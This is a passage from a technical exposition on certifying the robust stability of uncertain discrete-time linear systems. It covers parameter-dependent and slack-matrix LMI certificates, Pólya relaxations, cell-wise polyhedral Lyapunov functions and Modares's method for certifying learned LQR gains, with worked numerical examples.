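Keeping the first term rescues the method, and for a frozen parameter it costs little, since the expression is still affine in θ and linear in the unknowns. The function

P(η) = [0.82+0.36η 0; 0 1.18−0.36η]

then passes. At η = 0 the second-derivative expression is [1.18 −0.288; −0.288 0.10] and the decrease matrix is [0.689 −0.328; −0.328 0.171]. Both are positive definite, and the matrices at η = 1 are the same with the two states exchanged. The certificate in the table at the start fails this test although it is valid, because V's change under it is not convex in η for every state.

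### Separating P from the system matrix

The second route appeared in De Oliveira, Bernussou and Geromel (1999), *A new discrete-time robust stability conditions*. It adds an unknown matrix G, called a slack matrix, which need not be symmetric and has no meaning as an energy. Let M₁, …, M_N now denote the closed-loop matrices at the N corners, and let each corner have its own positive definite matrix Pⱼ. The condition is that

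[Pⱼ Mⱼ'G'; GMⱼ G+G'−Pⱼ]

be positive definite for every j, with the same G throughout. P no longer multiplies a system matrix, and G, which does, is the same at every corner.

The proof of stability takes three steps. Any admissible M is a weighted average of the corner matrices, M = α₁M₁ + … + α_N M_N, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Let P be the average of the Pⱼ with the same weights. Each entry of the block matrix is linear in the pair (Mⱼ, Pⱼ) as long as G is fixed, so averaging the N inequalities shows that

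[P M'G'; GM G+G'−P]

is positive definite too. Multiply this matrix on the left by [I −M'] and on the right by the transpose of [I −M']. The result is

P − M'G'M − M'GM + M'(G + G' − P)M = P − M'PM.

All the terms with G cancel. Since [I −M'] has full rank, the product is positive definite, so x'Px decreases under M. The weights were arbitrary, so this holds everywhere in the polytope.

If a common P exists, setting every Pⱼ and G equal to that P turns the condition into the block matrix for quadratic stability. The slack-matrix test therefore accepts everything that the common test accepts. In the example it accepts more: G = I works for the full interval, together with P = [0.6 0; 0 1.4] at η = 0 and P = [1.4 0; 0 0.6] at η = 1. The block matrix at η = 0 is

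[0.6 0 0.4 0; 0 1.4 1 0.4; 0.4 1 1.4 0; 0 0.4 0 0.6],

with smallest eigenvalue about 0.09, and the other end gives the same eigenvalues by symmetry. Two checks thus prove stability for every frozen η. With G = I the test even succeeds on ranges up to about 0.87 on either side of η = 0.5, where a common certificate stops at 0.3 and frozen stability at about 1.04.

The trick is an instance of Finsler's lemma. In the form given in *Existence of continuous or constant Finsler's variables for parameter dependent systems* (Ishihara, Kussaba and Borges, 2017), a quadratic form z'Qz is negative for all nonzero z with Bz = 0 exactly when some matrix X makes Q + XB + B'X' negative definite. Here z stacks the present state x on the next state y, the quadratic form is y'Py − x'Px, and the constraint Bz = 0 is Mx − y = 0. Choosing X with zeros in its upper half and G in its lower half gives the slack-matrix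 condition, up to signs.

For one known M, the lemma adds no conservatism, but over a whole uncertainty set, X might have to change with θ. Ishihara and colleagues show that a simpler multiplier, the number μ, can stay constant. If Q and B depend continuously on a parameter in a compact set, and for each value some μ makes Q − μB'B negative definite, then a single μ works for all of them. This does not justify using the same G for every θ, which is a real restriction. The matching X is −μB'/2, which changes with θ because B does. The corner argument also fails for this version because B'B contains M'M.

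Neither remedy is always better. Cox and colleagues compared them on a mass on a spring with a damper, simulated in steps of 1/20 of a second. They enlarged the box of stiffness and damping values until each method failed, keeping the damping constant and letting the stiffness change by a limited amount per step. When the stiffness changed slowly, their convexity test certified a clearly larger box than a slack-variable method. At intermediate rates of change, the slack-variable method seemed better, but their solver had numerical problems there, so they could not tell which method was ahead. They did not test a constant stiffness. In Modares's example, the slack matrix succeeds where the published convexity condition fails.

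The two tests also differ in size. For a system with four states and four uncertain parameters, an affine P has 50 unknowns, and the convexity test needs 16 decrease conditions and 64 second-derivative conditions. The slack-matrix test has 16 matrix conditions of twice the dimension and 176 unknowns, because each corner has its own P.

### Polynomials of higher degree

If the system is stable at every frozen θ, a polynomial certificate P(θ) always exists, but an affine one may not. For fixed θ, the Lyapunov equation P − M(θ)'PM(θ) = I is a system of n(n+1)/2 linear equations for the entries of P, with coefficients that are at most quadratic in θ when M(θ) is affine. By Cramer's rule, the solution is a matrix of polynomials divided by one determinant, d(θ). This determinant is the product of the factors 1 − λᵢλⱼ over all pairs i ≤ j of eigenvalues of M(θ), and it is positive whenever M(θ)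 is stable. A certificate multiplied by a positive number is still a certificate, so the polynomial d(θ)P(θ) proves stability at every frozen θ. Its degree is at most n(n+1) − 2, which is 4 for two states, 18 for four and 108 for ten.

Bliman (2004), in *An existence result for polynomial solutions of parameter-dependent LMIs*, proves this for a much wider class. If an LMI depends continuously on parameters in a compact set and has a solution at every parameter value, it has a solution that is polynomial in the parameters. A solution of a strict inequality at one θ still works nearby, so by compactness finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the set. Averaging the solutions with weights that vary smoothly from one neighbourhood to the next gives a continuous solution, since averages of solutions of an LMI are solutions. Gusev, in *Parameter-Dependent S-Procedure And Yakubovich Lemma*,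 states the existence of a continuous solution separately. A polynomial close enough to the continuous solution also satisfies the strict inequality.

Knowing that a polynomial exists does not produce its coefficients. The solver still faces an inequality for every θ, and a finite list of LMIs has to replace it. The calculation with C₁ to C₄ shows one way. Describe a point of the polytope by its weights α₁, …, α_N, and let P(α) be a homogeneous polynomial of degree g, meaning that all its terms have degree g. The weights add up to 1, so multiplying by powers of their sum changes nothing, and the decrease condition can be written as

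(α₁ + … + α_N)²P(α) − M(α)'P(α)M(α) is positive definite.

This is a homogeneous polynomial of degree g + 2 whose matrix coefficients are linear in the unknowns. If every coefficient is positive definite, the polynomial is positive definite at every α. *An Exact Stability Analysis Test for Single-Parameter* credits Chesi and co-authors with showing that homogeneous polynomials of this kind can characterise the robust stability of polytopic models.

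Positive coefficients are sufficient but not necessary. The polynomial a² − ab + b² is positive whenever a and b are nonnegative and not both zero, yet one coefficient is negative. Multiplying by (a + b)³ gives

a⁵ + 2a⁴b + a³b² + a²b³ + 2ab⁴ + b⁵,

and now every coefficient is positive. Pólya's theorem says that this always happens: any homogeneous polynomial that is positive on the whole set of weights gets positive coefficients after multiplication by a high enough power of the sum of the variables. A version for matrix coefficients also holds. One can therefore raise both the degree of P and the Pólya power, and if the system is stable at every frozen parameter, some finite combination succeeds. *Polynomial Optimization with Applications to Stability Analysis and Control* (2014) sets out affine and polynomial certificates on the set of weights and uses such results to state a necessary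 and sufficient LMI condition. The sum-of-squares method offers another hierarchy, in which one larger LMI certifies that the polynomial is a sum of squares.

The next table shows how quickly the sizes grow for a system with four states whose parameters lie in a box, without any Pólya multiplication. In each pair, the first number is the number of unknown entries of P, and the second is the number of 4-by-4 inequalities for the decrease. The second number does not include the conditions that P be positive.

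| Parameters | Corners | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20; 4 | 30; 5 | 50; 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 40; 20 | 100; 35 | 350; 84 |
| 3 | 8 | 80; 120 | 360; 330 | 3,300; 1,716 |
| 4 | 16 | 160; 816 | 1,360; 3,876 | 38,760; 54,264 |

With three parameters and degree 2, five Pólya multiplications raise the number of inequalities from 330 to 11,440. *Solving Large-Scale Robust Stability Problems by Exploiting the Parallel Structure* (2014) is useful here because it uses the structure of Pólya's theorem to divide the work among processors. Part of the growth comes from describing the parameter box by all its corners. For four parameters and degree 1, giving each parameter its own pair of weights and counting the degree in each parameter separately reduces the number of inequalities from 816 to 256.

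In practice, one starts with a certificate of low degree. Ramos and Peres (2001), in *A less conservative LMI condition for the robust stability*, proposed an early test for frozen parameters whose LMIs involve only the corner matrices. If such a test fails, the system may be unstable, or it may be stable but need a certificate of higher degree, so the user can raise the degree or look for an unstable parameter value.

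### Why no exact test is fast

The growth in the table comes partly from the difficulty of the problem itself, not only from Pólya's method. Ishihara and colleagues note that parameter-dependent LMIs are NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that solved all of them in polynomial time would also solve many problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One is the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A short construction turns this problem into a stability question.

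Let θᵢ = 1 or −1 record the group of node i, for k nodes. The sum of (θᵢ − θⱼ)² over all links is four times the number of links cut. Adding θ₁² + … + θₖ² makes this a positive definite quadratic form, θ'Wθ, equal to four times the cut plus k. Now let each θᵢ take any value between −1 and 1. Since the form is convex, its maximum over this box is still at a corner, where it describes a cut. For a number c, consider

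S(θ) = [W⁻¹ θ; θ' c] and M(θ) = I − εS(θ).

By the Schur complement, S(θ) is positive definite exactly when θ'Wθ is below c. If ε is small enough, M(θ) is stable exactly when S(θ) is positive definite. M(θ) is therefore stable on the whole box if and only if no cut has (c − k)/4 links or more. Running an exact and always fast stability test with different values of c would find the maximum cut.

M(θ) is symmetric, so P = I works wherever M(θ) is stable. The difficulty therefore comes from checking the 2ᵏ corners, not from the form of the certificate. The same construction shows that deciding quadratic stability on a box is also hard. The problem is tractable with a single parameter. *An Exact Stability Analysis Test for Single-Parameter* derives necessary and sufficient Lyapunov conditions for systems that depend polynomially on one parameter, by first converting them into an equivalent system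 with affine dependence.

Engineers also test frozen stability without a Lyapunov function, using the structured singular value, which John Doyle introduced in 1982. They write the closed loop as M(θ) = M₀ + LΔR, where M₀ is stable, L and R are known, and Δ is a diagonal matrix containing the parameters, each repeated as often as necessary. As the parameters grow from zero, the loop can lose stability only when an eigenvalue reaches the unit circle. At each point z on the circle, the structured singular value μ is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest Δ of this form that makes z an eigenvalue. If every parameter ranges between −1 and 1, the loop is stable for all parameter values exactly when μ is below 1 at every z.

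In the example, A(η) = A(0.5) + s·[0 −1; 1 0], where s = η − 0.5. The smallest real s that brings an eigenvalue to the unit circle is about 1.04, at z = 0.4 ± 0.92i, and an exact calculation of μ for real s gives this true limit of frozen stability. If the calculation also allows complex s, the certified range falls to about 0.33, because s = 0.33i produces an eigenvalue of exactly 1. That range is only slightly larger than the one a common certificate achieves.

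Computing μ exactly is also NP-hard when there are many real parameters, so software computes upper bounds from LMIs. The unknowns in these LMIs are called (D,G)-scalings. D encodes which entries of Δ belong to the same parameter, and G, which is unrelated to the slack matrix, encodes that the parameters are real. In *Robust Analysis with respect to Real Parameter Uncertainty*, Graham and de Oliveira bring the two approaches together for one real parameter. They give alternative LMI tests for the (D,G) calculation and show that a known sufficient condition for an affine P(θ) to exist is also necessary in that case.

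The practical differences are that μ must be bounded at every point of the circle, where a coarse grid can miss a narrow peak, and that the result applies only to constant parameters. A matrix function P(θ) can be reused when the parameter varies over time, if further conditions hold.

### When the gain is unknown too

If the designer may still change K, the term GMⱼ = G(Aⱼ + BⱼK) in the slack-matrix condition contains the product GBⱼK, with the known matrix Bⱼ between two unknowns, and no substitution makes it linear. Working with the transposed system avoids this. M and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, and the slack-matrix condition for the transpose is that

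[G+G'−Xⱼ (AⱼG+BⱼR)'; AⱼG+BⱼR Xⱼ]

be positive definite at every corner, where R stands for KG. Once a solver has found the Xⱼ, G and R, the gain is K = RG⁻¹. The argument used above now gives X − MXM' positive definite for every average X of the Xⱼ, which is equivalent to a decrease of x'X⁻¹x. The certificate is thus the inverse of an affine function of the weights.

Setting all Xⱼ equal to a symmetric G gives the design LMI for a common certificate, so the new condition is never worse. It also helps when K must have a prescribed pattern, for instance because each actuator can use only its own sensors. If K has to be block-diagonal, making G and R block-diagonal is enough and the matrices Xⱼ remain unrestricted, whereas the older LMI restricts the certificate itself.

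To produce a single gain, G and R must be the same at every corner. With separate matrices Gⱼ and Rⱼ, the formula would return a different gain at each corner, and the controller has no way to determine which one to apply. *About Reducing Conservatism in Robust Control Design of Discrete-Time Systems* (Daafouz, Bachelier and Bernussou, 2002) shows the effect of this restriction for parameters that may change at every step. When K is fixed, the paper's LMIs allow a separate slack matrix for each corner, and they have a solution if and only if a certificate interpolated between corner matrices exists. When K is unknown, the LMIs require one shared G and the condition is only sufficient, so a gain with such a certificate may exist even if the search fails.

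Their numerical example, with four states, one input and one uncertain parameter, tests how large the parameter range can be while a single gain still stabilises the system. The largest range is 0.9426 in their units with a common certificate, and 1.0788, about 14% more, with separate Xⱼ and a shared G. When they also impose a fixed limit on how strongly disturbances are amplified, the largest ranges are 0.8818 and 0.9999, a difference of 13%. How much a separate G at each corner would add is unknown, because no LMI is available for that design problem.

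## How does dividing the uncertainty set into cells help?

One can cut the uncertainty set into cells and find a separate common certificate for each cell, instead of looking for a formula P(θ). A frozen parameter stays in one cell while the system runs, so the certificate for that cell proves stability even if nobody knows which cell it is. Modares introduces these cell-wise certificates using the matrix A(η) = [0.4 1−η; η 0.4] from the earlier sections as an example, and then uses them in a training method for LQR gains.

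### Four rectangles for the example

Modares cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. On each cell the Lyapunov function is

V(x) = max(a|x₁|, b|x₂|),

with positive numbers a and b that differ from cell to cell. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 fill a rectangle. One step changes the first state to 0.4x₁ + (1−η)x₂, and

a|0.4x₁ + (1−η)x₂| ≤ 0.4·a|x₁| + (a/b)(1−η)·b|x₂| ≤ [0.4 + (a/b)(1−η)]·V(x).

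The same steps for the second state give the factor 0.4 + (b/a)η. V therefore shrinks whenever both factors are below 1. As η grows, the first state's factor falls and the second's rises, so it is enough to check the first factor at the left end of the cell and the second at the right end.

| Cell | a, b | First state, left end | Second state, right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | 0.595, 1 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
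| 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.875, 1 | 0.969 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 1.14, 1 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 0.65 to 1 | 1, 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.995 |

No factor exceeds 0.995, so the system is stable for every fixed η from 0 to 1, even though no common certificate exists for that range.

If there are four cells, their widths have to be unequal. On a cell from η₁ to η₂, both factors are below 1 if a/b lies between η₂/0.6 and 0.6/(1−η₁). Such a ratio exists only if η₂(1−η₁) is below 0.36. Four equal cells don't meet this condition, because the cell from 0.25 to 0.5 gives 0.375. Three cells of any widths also fail, because the first would have to end before 0.36, the second before 0.5625, and the third before 0.83, which leaves part of the interval uncovered.

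With ellipses, two cells are enough. For η between 0 and 0.5, take P = [1 0; 0 2]. The matrix P − A'PA is then

- [0.84 −0.4; −0.4 0.68] at η = 0,
- [0.34 −0.6; −0.6 1.43] at η = 0.5.

Both are positive definite, and P = [2 0; 0 1] covers the other half by symmetry. So dividing the interval brings success in this example. The flat sides of the rectangles are a disadvantage here, but they make a later step of the method much simpler.

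### Why a fine enough division succeeds

If a system depends continuously on its parameters and is stable at every frozen value in a closed, bounded uncertainty set, the set can be divided into finitely many cells, each with a single certificate. This follows from the compactness argument in the previous section, because a certificate for one parameter value also works for nearby values, and finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the set.

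The margin of stability determines how large the cells can be. Suppose one step at some parameter value multiplies a norm by at most λ. If another value changes the matrix by Δ, one step there multiplies the norm by at most λ + ‖Δ‖, so the certificate still holds if ‖Δ‖ is below 1 − λ. In the example at η = 0.5, λ is 0.9 in the Euclidean norm and changing η by s gives ‖Δ‖ = |s|, which guarantees a cell between 0.4 and 0.6. This estimate is cautious, since the exact limits found earlier are 0.2 and 0.8, but it shows why a loop close to instability needs many small cells.

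### Contraction sets with flat sides

A polyhedral contraction set has the form

X = {x : h₁'x ≤ 1, …, h_m'x ≤ 1},

where the vectors h₁, …, h_m are chosen so that X is bounded. Each inequality that matters contributes one flat face, called a facet. The corresponding Lyapunov function is V(x) = max h_r'x over all r, a maximum of linear pieces, and MX ⊆ λX means that V falls at least to λV(x) in one step. A rectangle has the four vectors (a, 0), (−a, 0), (0, b) and (0, −b). *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (2012) uses functions of this kind and notes that their level sets stay contractive when the system matrix varies arbitrarily within a polyhedral set.

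Restricting the search to polyhedra excludes no system that has a common certificate. In discrete time the proof is short. Let X be any convex contraction set with factor λ, and choose a polytope Y that encloses it closely, so that X ⊆ Y ⊆ (1+ε)X. For every matrix M in the uncertainty set,

MY ⊆ (1+ε)MX ⊆ (1+ε)λX ⊆ (1+ε)λY.

If ε is small enough that (1+ε)λ < 1, then Y is also a contraction set. A. P. Molchanov and E. S. Pyatnitskiy established results of this type in the 1980s. In *On universal classes of Lyapunov functions for linear switched systems*, Mason, Chitour and Sigalotti (2022) prove that, in continuous time, any family of functions that approximates every convex candidate arbitrarily well contains a Lyapunov function for each system that is exponentially stable under all switching.

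The drawback is that this can require many facets. For an ellipse in the plane, the argument above gives a symmetric polygon with 12 sides if λ = 0.96, 24 sides if λ = 0.99, and 72 sides if λ = 0.999. Mason and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of pieces is enough for all systems, even if each piece can be a polynomial up to some fixed degree. Researchers had generally assumed this, but Mason and colleagues knew of no earlier explicit proof.

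Polynomials in the state are an alternative to polyhedra. *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions* (2018) cites Parrilo and Jadbabaie's theorem that every stable switched linear system in discrete time has a polynomial Lyapunov function, which need not be convex. Convexity matters here because checking only the corners of a cell relies on the contraction set being convex.

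### Building a polyhedron from counterexamples

Searching directly for the vectors h₁, …, h_m is not a convex problem, because V has to decrease at every state, and which linear piece determines V at each state depends on the unknown vectors. Counterexample-guided methods avoid this by alternating between proposing a candidate and searching for a counterexample to it, as Masti and colleagues do for quadratic certificates. Their counterexamples are uncertain matrices, but for polyhedral certificates, states can also serve as counterexamples.

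In the simulation described below, Modares starts from a box, uses linear programs to find the largest violation of MX ⊆ λX over the cell, and adds a facet that removes it. The process is small enough to follow by hand for the example, on the cell from 0 to 0.5 with λ = 0.96:

1. Start from the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1. At η = 0 the state (1, 1) moves to (1.4, 0.4), far outside the square scaled by 0.96. To prevent this, require |0.4x₁ + x₂| ≤ 0.96.
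2. The state (1, 0.56) is a vertex of the new set. At η = 0.5 it moves to (0.68, 0.724), where 0.4x₁ + x₂ is 0.996. The scaled set allows only 0.96² = 0.9216. Tracing this limit back one step gives the new requirement |0.66x₁ + 0.6x₂| ≤ 0.9216.
3. No violation remains. The set is an octagon, and V falls by at least 4% at every step for every η in the cell.

Exchanging the two states gives an octagon for the cell from 0.5 to 1. Two octagons can therefore replace four rectangles, and in general, using shapes with more facets can reduce the number of cells needed.

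The cuts never remove a state that belongs to a smaller contraction set with the same λ, because such a state must satisfy each new inequality or its image would leave the scaled set. When the process ends, it therefore leaves the largest contraction set inside the starting box. If λ is below the joint spectral radius on the cell, no such set exists and the cuts never end, so the user has to stop them and try a larger λ or a smaller cell.

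Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems*, work in continuous time and obtain a stronger guarantee. Their algorithm keeps a finite set of states at which earlier candidates failed. One linear program computes a candidate that behaves correctly at these states, and further linear programs check it everywhere else. The user sets limits on the function's eccentricity, which measures how elongated its level sets are, and its robustness, which measures how much the dynamics could change before the proof fails. After a bounded number of rounds, the algorithm returns a valid function or proves that none exists within these limits. It does not limit the number of pieces in advance. Their tests include a family of stable systems with two to nine states.

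Modares refers to Monir and Soudjani (2026), *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*, for the construction of the polyhedra. They address a different problem, choosing actions in a decision process whose transition probabilities are known only as intervals. They treat the repeated updating of the value estimates as a switched system with an uncertain matrix. An earlier version of their method used ellipsoids. They switched to polyhedra because facets can line up with the boundaries at which the system switches, which gives a tighter region around the target values.

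### From a contraction set to linear inequalities in K

Searching for a new certificate every time a learned gain changes during training would be slow. Modares fixes the certificates first and then determines which gains they certify. With polyhedra, those gains are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities.

Take one cell with corners θ₁, …, θ_N, where A and B depend affinely on θ. Let X be the contraction set for this cell, with facet vectors h_r and vertices ξ_q. The aim is that (A(θ) + B(θ)K)X ⊆ λX for every θ in the cell. Since λX consists of the points z with h_r'z ≤ λ for every r, this is the same as

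h_r'(A(θ) + B(θ)K)x ≤ λ for every facet r, every x in X and every θ in the cell.

For a fixed θ the left side is linear in x, so over X it is largest at a vertex ξ_q. For a fixed x it is affine in θ, so over the cell it is largest at a corner θ_v. It is therefore enough to require

h_r'A(θ_v)ξ_q + h_r'B(θ_v)Kξ_q ≤ λ

for every combination of facet, vertex and corner. Everything except K is a known number, so each combination gives one linear inequality in the entries of K. This is the content of Modares's first lemma, which states it for matrices reconstructed from data. The inequalities describe exactly the gains that the given sets certify, with no loss from checking only finitely many points. The gains that satisfy them for all cells form a polytope.

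An ellipse with fixed P would also give a convex condition on K, because the block matrix [P M'P; PM P] is affine in K, but the condition would be a matrix inequality. Linear inequalities are faster to check, and a training step constrained by them becomes a quadratic program instead of a semidefinite one.

In the example, let the input reach only the second state, so that B = [0; 1] and K = [k₁ k₂]. Each of the four rectangles has four facets and four vertices, and each cell has two corners, which makes 4·4·4·2 = 128 inequalities. With λ = 0.995 on every cell, all of them follow from these three lines:

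- |0.4 + k₂| ≤ 0.407 − 1.681k₁,
- |0.4 + k₂| ≤ 0.400 − 0.595k₁,
- |0.4 + k₂| ≤ 0.995 + 1.681k₁.

Each of the three lines represents two linear inequalities, so six of the 128 inequalities are enough to define the set of certified gains, which is a hexagon. The middle line comes from the cell from 0.65 to 1, and the other two come from the cell from 0 to 0.35. The two inner cells add no further restrictions. The gain K = 0 satisfies the middle line with equality, so it lies on the boundary of the hexagon.

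### Removing redundant inequalities

Modares shortens the list of inequalities without changing the set of certified gains. A corner of a cell can be dropped if its matrices are a weighted average of those at other corners. A vertex of the contraction set can be dropped for a given facet and corner if no permitted gain makes it the worst vertex. Linear programs then test the remaining inequalities one at a time. Each maximises the left side of one inequality over all permitted gains that satisfy the others. If the maximum does not exceed the right side, the others imply this inequality and it can be dropped. Each test uses only the inequalities still on the list, so exactly one of two identical inequalities remains.

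If the polytope still has too many facets, Modares uses a smaller polytope inside it. The algorithm starts at the centre of the largest ball that fits into the set of certified gains, moves outward to the boundary in a few evenly spread directions, and connects the points it reaches. If this inner polytope later blocks a training step that the full set would allow, the algorithm adds the blocked boundary point as a new vertex. Every gain in the enlarged polytope is still certified, because the full set is convex.

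One set of certificates covers only some of the stabilising gains, so Modares prepares several families. Each family assigns one polyhedron and one λ to every cell, and yields its own polytope of gains. A gain is certified if it lies in at least one of these polytopes. Their union need not be convex, so the line segment between gains from two families may leave the certified region. Each training step therefore stays within one family's polytope, and the algorithm selects the family that allows the longest step.

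Keeping the families whole is optional, but it simplifies the search. For a frozen parameter, a gain is stable if each cell has a valid polyhedron, even if the polyhedra come from different families. With five families and four cells, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, each with its own polytope of gains. Using them all would certify at least as many gains, but the number of polytopes to track would grow quickly.

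### The three-state simulation

Modares tests the method on a system with three states and one input,

A = [0.4 0.5 0; 0.5 0.4 0; 0 0.3 0.5] and B = [0; 1; 0.5].

The upper left block is the earlier example at η = 0.5. The uncertainty set comes from a short data record, and in it the two coupling entries a₁₂ and a₂₁ each range from 0.05 to 0.95. The other ten entries of A and B are known much more precisely. Modares divides the set into four cells of equal width along a₁₂ and does not split the other eleven coordinates.

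Building the polyhedra requires a gain that stabilises every model in the set. The LQR gain for the central model is unsuitable because its closed loop has a spectral radius of 1.13 at one corner. A numerical search for the gain that minimises the largest spectral radius over the corners finds one with a worst case of 0.66. Modares combines 60% of the LQR gain with 40% of this robust gain, which gives K₀ = [−0.398 −0.455 0.002]. Of the mixtures for which the construction succeeded, this is the closest to the LQR gain.

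For each cell, λ is the smallest value on a grid with steps of 0.02 at which the cutting process ends. The table shows the results for one of the five families. The last column is the product of the previous two.

| Range of a₁₂ | λ | Facets | Vertices | Facet-vertex pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.28 | 0.66 | 56 | 100 | 5,600 |
| 0.28 to 0.50 | 0.78 | 14 | 24 | 336 |
| 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.88 | 10 | 16 | 160 |
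| 0.73 to 0.95 | 0.96 | 18 | 32 | 576 |

The state decays quickly in the first cell and slowly in the last, yet the first polyhedron is by far the most complicated, probably because of how λ was chosen. A polyhedron needs many facets when λ is close to the best rate possible on its cell, whether that rate is fast or slow. With a slightly larger λ in the first cell, the polyhedron might have had far fewer than 56 facets.

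The cells have 6,672 facet-vertex pairs in total, and each pair must satisfy its inequality at every corner of its cell. If all twelve matrix entries varied independently, a cell would have 2¹² = 4,096 corners, and the full list would contain about 27 million inequalities. Modares avoids listing them all by using cutting planes, a method that starts with a few inequalities and adds others only when a gain violates them. Once redundant inequalities are removed, 21 inequalities in the three entries of K describe the certified gains exactly. The other four families need 33, 36, 28 and 19. All this happens before training, and the algorithm uses only these short lists during training.

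The short lists are encouraging, but they come from a system whose gain has three entries. A polytope in three dimensions often has few facets even when thousands of inequalities define it. A system with ten states and three inputs has a gain with thirty entries, and the simulation does not show how many inequalities would remain for a system of that size.

### What limits the method

Cutting each of k parameters into four intervals produces 4ᵏ cells, which is 64 cells for three parameters and almost 17 million for twelve. The simulation needs few cells because it cuts only one coordinate, which works only if the certificates remain valid over the full range of the others. Each cell still has 2ᵏ corners, as many as the original box.

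Polyhedra also become more complicated as the number of states grows. A box in ten dimensions has 20 facets but 1,024 vertices. A polytope with 56 facets has at most 108 vertices in three dimensions but can have 24,752 in six. Every facet is paired with every vertex, so the number of inequalities grows with the number of vertices.

Limiting the number of pieces makes the search hard in another way. Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polyhedral Lyapunov function with a given number of pieces exists. Their proof is for continuous-time systems that follow different linear dynamics in different regions of the state space, so it does not directly cover Modares's cells. The difficulty arises in their algorithm when a candidate fails at some state because the piece that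 is largest there does not decrease. The next candidate can either make this piece decrease at that state or make one of the other pieces larger there. With m pieces, this gives m options, and the algorithm may have to explore all of them after every failure. The cutting process avoids this branching by adding as many facets as it needs.

The effort can still be worthwhile. For example, a damped oscillator whose dynamics differ between the four quadrants of the plane has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, but the algorithm finds a polyhedral one with four pieces.

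The set of certified gains also depends on the gain used to build the certificates. In the example with one input, the rectangles were made for K = 0. The gain K = [−0.7 −0.4] gives the closed loop [0.4 1−η; η−0.7 0], whose spectral radius is at most 0.84 for every η between 0 and 1, lower than the 0.9 of the zero gain. But this gain lies outside the hexagon, because the third of the lines above would require 0 ≤ −0.18. Failing the inequalities therefore doesn't show that a gain is unstable. Here the contraction set for the cell from 0 to 0.35 has the wrong shape. No rectangle would work for this gain, because at η = 0 it would need a/b below 0.6 for the first state and above 0.7 for the second. An ellipse can certify the same closed loop.

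Using several families reduces this dependence. One could also rebuild the certificates around the current gain from time to time, but training would have to pause for each rebuild. Modares names adaptive certificates as future work.

### Cells or polynomials?

A cell-wise certificate is a function of the parameter as well, one that is constant on each cell and jumps at the borders. A polynomial P(θ) changes smoothly, and one formula may replace many cells. On the interval from 0 to 1, the example needs

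- one affine certificate P(η),
- two cells with ellipses or octagons,
- or four cells with rectangles.

The difference can be much larger with many parameters. For twelve parameters, an affine certificate has thirteen unknown matrices, while cutting every coordinate once produces 2¹² = 4,096 cells. However, an affine certificate may be too simple, and raising its degree also quickly increases the number of unknown matrices.

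Dividing the uncertainty set into cells makes the certificate easier to check. Within a cell the certificate does not depend on θ, so testing the corners is exact and does not require the convexity conditions, slack matrices or Pólya multiplications of the previous section. Each cell is a separate problem, so the cells can be checked in parallel. If the test fails on one cell, only that cell needs to be divided further, whereas raising the degree of a polynomial enlarges the whole problem. Cells therefore suit a system with one or two dominant uncertainties and a small region that is close to instability.

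When the gain is unknown, the slack-matrix design LMI finds K and the certificate together and needs no stabilising gain to start from. Dividing the uncertainty set does not make this LMI less conservative if all cells share the matrices G and R, because the corners of the original set are also corners of some cells, and conditions that hold at those corners hold everywhere between them. Giving each cell its own G and R does not solve this, because the LMI would then no longer yield a single gain. Modares computes the certificates first and the gain afterwards, which allows a separate certificate for every cell and still produces one gain for the whole set, but requires a suitable K₀.

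## What if the parameter changes while the controller is running?

A certificate that varies with the parameter proves less than a common one. It guarantees a decrease only while the parameter stays put, and each change replaces the function that has to decrease. In the example from Modares, the cell containing η = 0 has the certificate V = max(0.595|x₁|, |x₂|), and the cell containing η = 1 has V = max(|x₁|, 0.595|x₂|). Let η alternate between 1 and 0, start the state at (1, 0), and measure each step with the certificate of the current cell:

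| Step | η | State before the step | V before | V after, same certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | (0.4, 1) | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | (1.16, 0.4) | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | (0.46, 1.32) | 1.32 | 0.90 |

V falls by at least 30% in every step, as the certificates guarantee. But each change of certificate multiplies V by 1/0.595, or about 1.68, which more than cancels the fall. This produces the growth found earlier, by a factor of about 1.30 every two steps.

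A common certificate stays the same when the parameter changes. By the joint spectral radius result, a common certificate of some shape exists exactly when the system is stable under every sequence of parameter values, so it is the right test for a parameter that can change arbitrarily fast. In the example, no common certificate exists from r = 0.3 on, so if η can jump, some sequence of its values makes the system unstable.

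Many real parameters change over time but can't jump at every step. A rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, and a robot arm gets heavier when it picks something up. A certificate that varies with the parameter can cover such cases if V falls more between parameter changes than it rises when they happen. The numerical bounds for the example below were calculated separately and don't come from Modares.

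### Slow drift

Suppose η changes by δ during a step. The next value of V uses the new weights, so the decrease condition becomes

P(η) − A(η)'P(η+δ)A(η) is positive definite.

Take the affine certificate from earlier, P(η) = [η+0.1 0; 0 1.1−η]. While η is constant, each step leaves at most 81% of V, and the worst case is η = 0.5. A change of δ then raises each weight by at most |δ|. Neither weight is below 0.1, so V grows by a factor of at most 1 + 10|δ|. Altogether, one step multiplies V by at most

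0.81·(1 + 10|δ|),

which is below 1 if |δ| is below about 0.023. At that speed η may wander over the whole interval from 0 to 1 forever, and the state still goes to zero.

This bound is crude because it combines the slowest decrease, which occurs in the middle of the interval, with the largest relative change of the weights, which occurs at the ends. Checking the matrix condition itself over the interval shows that the same P tolerates changes of up to about 0.28 per step. The certificate

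P(η) = [η+0.5 0; 0 1.5−η],

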